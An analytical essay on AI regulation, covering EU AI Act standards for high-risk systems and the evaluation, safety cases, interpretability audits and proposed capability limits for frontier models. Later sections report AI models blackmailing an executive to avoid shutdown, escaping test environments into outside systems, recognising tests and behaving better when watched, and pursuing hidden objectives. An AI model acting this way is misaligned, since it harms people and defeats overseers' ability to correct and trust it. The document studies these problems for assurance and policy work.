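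Many companies already advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission decided that it would not do for Article 17, because its goals and definitions do not match the act's. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks, and chooses from a list of controls, giving reasons for those it leaves out. In a webinar, BSI (2026) compared the standard with what Article 17 requires:

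| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the act | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with a choice of controls |
| Procedures for managing data | A choice of controls |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
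| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

EN 18286 is meant to fill these gaps. BSI has a commercial interest in new standards, but its comparison agrees with the Commission's reasoning.

Suppose an employer wants to buy a program that screens CVs, and the seller has both certificates. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an auditor found a working AI management system in the company, or in the part of it that the certificate names. The company assesses risks, applies the controls it chose and reviews the results. A certificate under EN 18286 would mean that the company has procedures for the duties in Article 17, which include planning tests for each product, keeping records, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents.

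Neither certificate shows the employer how often the program is wrong or that an outsider has tested it. The act does not require a certificate under EN 18286, because the presumption of conformity comes from following the standard. That presumption covers only Article 17, so the seller still has to show by other means that the program is accurate enough.

The procedures can still do some good. A working quality system passes a warning, such as Boeing's record of a test pilot's slow reaction, to somebody who has to act on it. But it can only pass on problems that somebody in the company has noticed, and a company may never notice that its program rejects the wrong people.

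### A CV screener with 95 per cent accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. The maker must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and how it was measured. The article sets no numerical levels. The Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

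Suppose the instructions for the CV screener claim 95 per cent accuracy, and 10,000 people apply for jobs, of whom 500 are suitable. All three of these programs would be right about 9,500 applicants:

| Program | Suitable people recommended | Unsuitable people recommended | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| B | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| C | 450 | 450 | 95% |

Program A rejects everybody. Program C finds nearly all the suitable people but requires the employer to hold 900 interviews. Overall accuracy does not distinguish the three programs, so somebody has to choose another metric, such as the share of suitable people the program finds. The choice between B and C also depends on how many extra interviews an employer should accept to avoid overlooking a suitable applicant. Engineers can calculate how many interviews each program requires and how many suitable applicants it overlooks,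 but they cannot derive the acceptable trade-off from those numbers.

The test population matters just as much. If 8 per cent of applicants have foreign degrees, and the program is right about 72 per cent of them and 97 per cent of everybody else, its overall accuracy is

0.92 × 97 + 0.08 × 72 = 95 per cent

An employer with more foreign applicants would see a lower figure. To find the weakness, the maker has to think of testing this group separately and have enough examples. With 100 such applicants in the test, the 72 per cent would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Applicants also change, and if most of them start writing their CVs with a language model, a test on older CVs may no longer predict performance well.

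The maker will probably use past recruiters' decisions to define who counts as suitable. In that case, "95 per cent accurate" means that the program agrees with those recruiters 95 per cent of the time, including when they were unfair. Nobody knows how the people they rejected would have done in the job. The definition of sepsis caused a similar problem for Epic's model.

An employer could learn more by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. Program B rejects 9,500 applicants, of whom 250, or one in 38, are suitable. Finding ten of these mistakes would therefore take about 380 extra interviews, work the employer bought the program to avoid.

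Testing robustness requires its own list of disturbances. Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and inconsistencies, including those caused by its interaction with people. For the CV screener, testers could save 1,000 CVs in a different layout and count how many recommendations change. If 30 do, layout has affected those applicants' chances. Layout is an easy case because everybody agrees that it should not matter. It is less clear whether the recommendation should change if an applicant writes "helped to lead" instead of "led", or leaves a two-year gap unexplained. Before testing such cases, somebody has to decide which differences between applicants are relevant to the job.

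The AI Act treats inputs designed to fool a model as a matter of cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers usually discuss them under robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms with the research, partly to help the people drafting the standards.

What each party could know about the screener is limited:

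| What has to be fixed | Who could know or decide it |
|---|---|
| Metric | The maker can calculate any of them, but choosing one is a value judgement |
| Population | The employer knows its applicants, and the maker knows the test data |
| Correct answers | Nobody for rejected applicants, unless an employer follows some of them up |
| Pass mark | Legislators, a standards committee or the maker, by weighing one kind of mistake against the other |
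| Disturbances | Testers for layout and file format; people who know the job for differences in content |

prEN 18229-2 has to cover CV screeners, exam markers and medical devices, so it can hardly set a pass mark for any of them. It could still help this buyer a lot by requiring the seller to publish both kinds of mistake, results for different groups, and the source of the "correct" answers. With that information, the buyer would reject Program A.

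### What a recruiter has to understand

The act relies on people to oversee the system, especially where risks remain after the maker has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker to supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

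When program B or C marks an applicant as "recommended", the recommendation is right half the time, because these programs recommend as many unsuitable people as suitable ones. A recruiter who has read only that the program is 95 per cent accurate would probably conclude that its recommendations are right 19 times out of 20. To interpret the output correctly, the recruiter needs to know what share of recommendations are right, calculated for this employer's applicants. It also helps to know that the program predicts what earlier recruiters would have decided, and that its training data included hardly any foreign degrees.

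Even a recruiter who knows all this will mostly see the program's mistaken recommendations, because interviews reveal that those candidates are unsuitable. The mistakes that harm applicants are the rejections of suitable people, which nobody reviews. A well-trained overseer with a working "stop" button does not help these applicants unless the employer also pays somebody to read rejected CVs.

A maker can satisfy much of this on paper by providing a training course and warning about automation bias in the manual. But knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect people from it. A stronger test would be to include some CVs with known wrong recommendations in a recruiter's normal work and count how many the recruiter corrects. A maker who assumes that recruiters will notice errors is relying on a guess about how users will behave, as Boeing did with pilots.

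The software's own explanations may not supply the missing information. Under Article 14, overseers are to interpret the output with the tools and methods "available", so the duty is lighter where good tools do not exist. A language model that ranks the CVs can also write a fluent reason for each ranking, but that reason may not be what produced the ranking.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A lookalike who fools one of them will often fool the other, so their mistakes will not be independent. EU or national lawmakers who consider the rule disproportionate can also exempt police and border authorities from it.

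### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Recital 128 of the act defines this as a change that may affect the system's compliance with the act, such as a new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the maker described in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA takes a similar approach.

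This rule works only if somebody can tell whether a change affects compliance. Suppose the maker retrains the CV screener, and its overall accuracy rises from 95 to 95.5 per cent while its accuracy for people with foreign degrees falls from 72 to 60 per cent. The program has improved and needs no reassessment if the maker's standard is overall accuracy, but it may no longer comply if the standard covers each group. Without an agreed measure of appropriate accuracy, the maker can argue either way. The maker also does any reassessment itself, with no outsider involved.

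An employer that substantially modifies the program, or turns a general chatbot into a CV screener, takes on the maker's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original maker to give the employer its technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A chatbot company is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that does so anyway may have to vouch for software it knows little about.

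### Why the standards are late

Part of the delay comes from committee procedure. JTC 21 works by consensus, and it received its first instructions before the law was final. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The first standard to be finished, on quality management, was also the easiest to adapt from existing ones, because engineers have written such standards for decades.

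Immature measurement explains more, at least for accuracy, robustness and oversight. A better-organised committee might have delivered a text on time, but it could not have known how well rejected applicants would have performed. EN 18286 came first, which fits both explanations equally well, so the order of publication does not show which mattered more.

The committee also has to make choices that are usually left to politics, such as the choice between programs B and C. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. The Ombudsman had earlier said that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones (statement reprinted in IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

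Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. The Commission replied that it must monitor the process closely and check the results, but that it was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". It can reject a standard that falls short of the law, though a word like "appropriate" gives it little to check against.

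The Commission had pointed out earlier that consumer groups, trade unions and equality bodies take part in this work much more than in other product standards. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much influence these groups have. When the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, Commission officials said they had no documents showing them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that she had nevertheless asked for more openness about how these standards are made.

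There is a good case for standards that prescribe a process and leave the numbers open. If the committee had met its first deadline by requiring 95 per cent accuracy from hiring software, program A would have passed. A rule that makes companies choose a metric, justify it and keep records can improve as people learn more, and it gives authorities something definite to challenge. Fixed figures could also exclude better methods invented after the committee voted.

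This is a convincing reason not to set numbers yet, but a weaker reason to grant a presumption of conformity. If an accuracy standard leaves every important choice to the maker, and authorities must then presume that the system is accurate enough, the maker gets legal certainty even though nobody has established that the system is accurate enough. The Commission could list such a standard with a restriction, or wait for standards on particular uses, where it is easier to agree on what to measure.

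### Machinery moves to its own law

Regulation 2026/1744 took machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime, leaving only a few of the act's provisions in force for it, as was already the case for aircraft and cars. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the act's rules on accuracy, oversight, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act and get the presumption of conformity.

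A camera that guards a stamping press would therefore face much the same demands under a different law, though the change could make them easier to express as numbers. A committee that writes standards only for presses can specify hand speed, stopping time and lighting, and can limit how often the camera may miss a hand during a stroke. The committee would still need test pictures that represent every hand and glove in every factory.

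## Evaluations and safety cases for frontier AI models

The standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act suit products with a stated purpose, such as screening CVs. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time of its release, has no single purpose. Customers use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web. The European Commission has asked for harmonised standards only for high-risk systems, so none exist for frontier models, and no accredited body certifies that these models are safe.

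Frontier AI companies test their own models, invite some outsiders to test them too, and publish arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do and what it tends to do.

### Who checks a frontier model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework that sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, is roughly the point at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Each company chooses its own thresholds, designs the tests and decides whether its model has reached them.

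Companies also assess their own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February 2026 to have an in-house method for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic said it would assess this in its own report, and in October it declared the goal complete, almost three months early. It may well have met the goal, but it did not need anyone outside the company to confirm this.

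The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most capable models to show that they assess and reduce "systemic" risks, as the AI Act requires. A company that signs the code sends a safety framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. It must also name the people responsible for risk. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Following the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that.

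The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company may do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A model can therefore still go on sale if the search fails. The United States was stricter with self-starting stamping presses, which stayed illegal when nobody applied to validate them.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require outside testing of the model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside checks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A developer that breaks its framework or lies about it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation,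 but one that writes a weak framework and follows it probably complies.

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the accord's terms.

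| Scheme | Who tests the model | Who checks the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company, and outsiders it invites | Nobody has to |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | The company | California's attorney general can sue over false statements or broken promises |
| White House accord | The company | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |

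Governments and non-profits do some independent testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025, but developers decide whether to give it access.

### A safety case for a model, claim by claim

A company that wants to justify a release can write a safety case, as the makers of driverless cars do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for a general-purpose model. Aircraft engineers start from a specification and a list of known ways the aircraft can fail, whereas a model's developers train it to predict text and find out afterwards what it can do. Retraining the model or connecting it to new tools can also change what it can do.

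One possible harm is that the model breaks into another organisation's computers without permission. The developer can first claim that the model is unable to do this. If that is true, nobody needs to know whether the model would do it if it could. Otherwise, the developer has to claim that the model would not do it.

| Claim | Evidence | What has to be true of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in takes certain skills | Experts study past attacks | The model has no other way in |
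| The model lacks those skills | It fails a set of hacking tasks | The tasks are no harder than real break-ins, and the testers got the model's best work |
| It will still lack them after release | It fails even with good tools and extra training | Nobody finds better tools or training later |
| It does not break in even when it could | It keeps to the rules in staged situations | The situations resemble those in real use |
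| It will behave the same way in use | Its conduct is similar across many tests | It cannot tell a test from real use, or doesn't act on the difference |

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published alongside the model in February 2026, shows the inability argument becoming harder to support. The model solved nearly every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking problems, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. Most of the automated tests of the model's ability to do AI research had also become too easy for it. To decide whether the model had reached Anthropic's threshold for this ability, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher within three months.

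The staff used the model every day, so their view has some value. But a poll of 16 employees had replaced a test of the model, so the threshold now depended on what they expected of the next three months rather than on measured performance.

Once the inability claim fails, the safety case depends on how the model tends to behave. Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, to test an early version of Opus 4.6 for deception and similar behavior. Apollo found nothing serious, but the model frequently wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies from the results without much more work.

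Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. These incidents disprove the claim that models never break into outside systems, so a developer can claim only that break-ins are rare, and has to say how rare.

### Why a clean record cannot prove absence

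In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued that tests of behaviour cannot support the most important of these claims. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Laws and codes increasingly ask for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as an objective it conceals.
2. Nearly all the evidence comes from giving the model tasks and recording what it does.
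3. A model that has the property but hides it during the tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. So the record cannot distinguish the two, and a clean one does not prove that the property is absent.

The conclusion follows if the third step holds, and as a point about proof it is hard to dispute. But the third step describes a model that hides perfectly. For any other model, a clean record still changes the odds. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would give itself away somewhere in the tests with probability q. A model without the objective always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result is

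0.1 × (1 − q) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9)

| Chance that the tests would expose a hidden objective (q) | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The top row represents Seth and Sankarapu's argument. The other rows show that the value of testing depends on how hard concealment is, which nobody has measured for a frontier model. Concealment was probably very hard for 2022 models, which could barely follow a plan for a page. If newer models are better at it, q falls, and the same clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a more dangerous model.

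Evaluators can raise q by making tests that look like ordinary work, running many different kinds of tests, and examining samples of real use. They don't need this reasoning to interpret a bad result, because a single break-in is enough to show that a model can break into a system and sometimes will.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to support claims about limits on bias, robustness against specified disturbances, and the presence of a capability. They also accept them for narrow limits on capability, but not for the claim that a model's capacity for catastrophe is bounded. They require other evidence for claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing toolkit, does best in their survey because most of its claims are of the kind that tests can support.

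Seth and Sankarapu survey 21 laws, codes and guidelines, and rate whether outsiders have enough access to verify what each one requires. They give SB 53 the worst rating and the EU code the middle one. These ratings are less well supported than their central argument. They checked only four of the 21 against the legal text, and they wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties. SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they assess risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that regulators may have deliberately chosen such duties because proof is unattainable.

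They also answer the objection that aviation manages with tests and safety cases. They reply that aviation succeeds partly because physics limits what an aircraft can do and engineers know comparatively well how it can fail. The 737 MAX crashes showed that this knowledge has gaps, but a stabiliser does not behave better when it is being inspected.

### Models that recognise tests

Some certified machines have performed better during inspection than in normal use. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

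Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests. As far as anyone knows, no developer sets out to train a language model to recognise evaluations. But a model could still learn to do so, because its training data include descriptions of AI evaluations and many tests look artificial, with an overly neat dilemma and passwords left within easy reach.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested how well AI models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some of each kind, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human judges scored 0.92.

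A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested this the same year in a fictional company, where the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to state whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test.

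That gap could distort a safety figure badly. If a model took 80 per cent of such scenarios for tests, evaluators would record blackmail in

0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1 = 16 per cent

of runs, although the rate in situations it believed to be real would be 55 per cent. The experiment does not prove that the belief caused the difference. Whatever made some runs seem real may also have made blackmail more likely, and the reason a model writes down is not always the one that determines its action.

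Apollo's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a similar problem. The model behaved deceptively much less often than its predecessors, but in 58 per cent of runs it mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the drop in deceptive behaviour.

All these figures depend on the model stating its suspicion. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If future models mention tests less often, evaluators will not be able to conclude that the models recognise fewer tests.

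### What looking inside adds

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. If two models behave identically but only one is concealing something, their activations might differ.

A blind audit tests whether investigators can find a secret that somebody else has planted. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from the flawed scoring system used in its training, even where this made its answers worse. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

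Seth and Sankarapu cite this as a success for interpretability, which it partly was. But the three successful teams also relied on the training data, which contained documents about the scoring system's flaws, so the experiment cannot show how much the activations contributed. It also tested only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it did not measure how often such teams would report one in a model that had none.

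A larger experiment in 2026 used AuditBench, a set of 56 models built by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues. The models contain 14 kinds of planted behaviour that they do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent varied prompts. This weakens the claim that finding hidden objectives requires internal evidence, at least when the objectives are planted. An objective that arose by accident in training might be harder to find by either method.

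A probe is a simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high when a model is being deceptive. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo built one for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model, and tested it on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. Its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

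The researchers did not think the probe was good enough to be a robust defence, despite these impressive figures. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would point to a deceptive answer. The researchers also measured the error rates in scenarios where they already knew which answers were deceptive. If nobody has spotted a model's deception, there are no labelled examples to check the probe against.

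Researchers can also use a model's internals to test whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed it, and repeated the evaluation. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, an effect they could not have found by questioning the model alone.

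Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts, which would have restored the separability assumption. Lindsey now writes that a complete account has proved difficult, so the team has turned to work that can help safety within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

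Britain's AISI is similarly cautious in its *Technical primer* (2026) on how well people can monitor AI systems, which describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as "poorly understood". Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects the field to be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests therefore applies to internal tests as well. Either kind can expose a fault, but the less likely a test is to catch one, the less a clean result shows.

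### Perplexity as a limit on capability

If nobody can certify that a model is safe, companies could at least agree not to build models beyond a certain strength until they can monitor them. They would need to agree on a number for that strength. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence and, before each word, gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

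(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693 + 1.386) ÷ 4 = 1.04

Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. (Real models predict fragments of words.)

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that AI companies agree on a limit for pretraining loss and not cross it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and the loss measures its prediction error. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for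 GPT-3.5, and models started to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76.

This had some scientific basis. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. Some abilities appeared only below a certain loss. Evaluators also have less reason to worry about concealment when they measure loss than when they run a hacking test, because they compute loss from the probabilities that a model assigns before later training could teach it to hold back.

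But the later training now matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for good answers, can make a pretrained model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and a warning about this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives these figures, in which a higher score on Anthropic's index means a more capable model:

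| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1 and o3. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o1 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

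Kaplan also objects that a company could change the number by altering how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but can't compare their figures directly.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much such a limit would achieve. He analysed 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year:

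6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 0.52

So a limit on perplexity might at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent of the current speed. Ivanov doubts that the result fully applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into later training. He also gives an extreme example of how perplexity can mislead: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct words zero probability, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

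Even with a perfect measurement of loss, nobody would know where to set the limit. An engineer can use the stamping press's stopping time to calculate a safe distance, but no formula connects a loss of 0.76 with mathematical discovery, or a loss of 0.70 with any particular ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values.

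Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but harder to measure. A model that is good at escaping monitoring might also deliberately do badly on tests of that ability. Perplexity is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so it makes more sense as one of several warning signs than as the limit itself.

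### Graded audits or no certificate yet

According to The Rupture Brief, the essays by OpenAI's leaders name no outside body to verify the numbers. In a reply, Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Others have worked out how much these evaluators would need to see.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a company with limited time and access. At the highest, they check it continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. A buyer or government could ask for the level that suits the risk, much as a bank asks for a security chip evaluated at a certain level.

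Seth and Sankarapu propose grading the evidence as well as the access. In their proposed pilot, a company makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It supports the claim with a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the refusals stop. An outside verifier repeats all three on sealed hardware, against pass marks set in advance, such as an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe. They think the probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They do not think the full set is feasible yet for models with more than about 400 billion, the likely size of the leading models.

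The case against certifying now is that people would trust the certificate more than its evidence justifies. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if outsiders cannot reproduce it or if it goes further than its evidence. They worry that their own proposal could produce fragile assurance if people treated "the probe reproduced" as "the property is verified". A company could also train a model to satisfy the probe. If the pilot fails, they want lawmakers to demand narrower claims instead of accepting weaker proof. About 80 evaluations of security chips at high levels missed the same flaw in Infineon's code, which supports their concern.

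Supporters of audits can answer that customers already rely on the safety claims companies publish, and that without audits they have only the company's word. An auditor with access to the records could check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. These checks don't require a theory of what goes on inside the model, and the history of the 737 MAX suggests that their results are worth knowing.

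This answer is persuasive for audits, but it does not justify certifying a model as safe. An auditor could truthfully sign that a company followed its published framework, that a named version of a model failed certain hacking tasks even after skilled people spent two weeks trying to make it succeed, or that it broke the rules in 12 of 4,000 staged runs. No auditor, whatever their level of access, can yet truthfully sign that a model has no hidden objective. A grade such as "level 2" would obscure the differences between these claims, so the certificate would have to state them.

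Seth and Sankarapu's pilot also requires the verifier to publish the result even when the check fails. Any scheme could adopt this rule now. Without it, a company could pay for several audits and show its customers only the best one.
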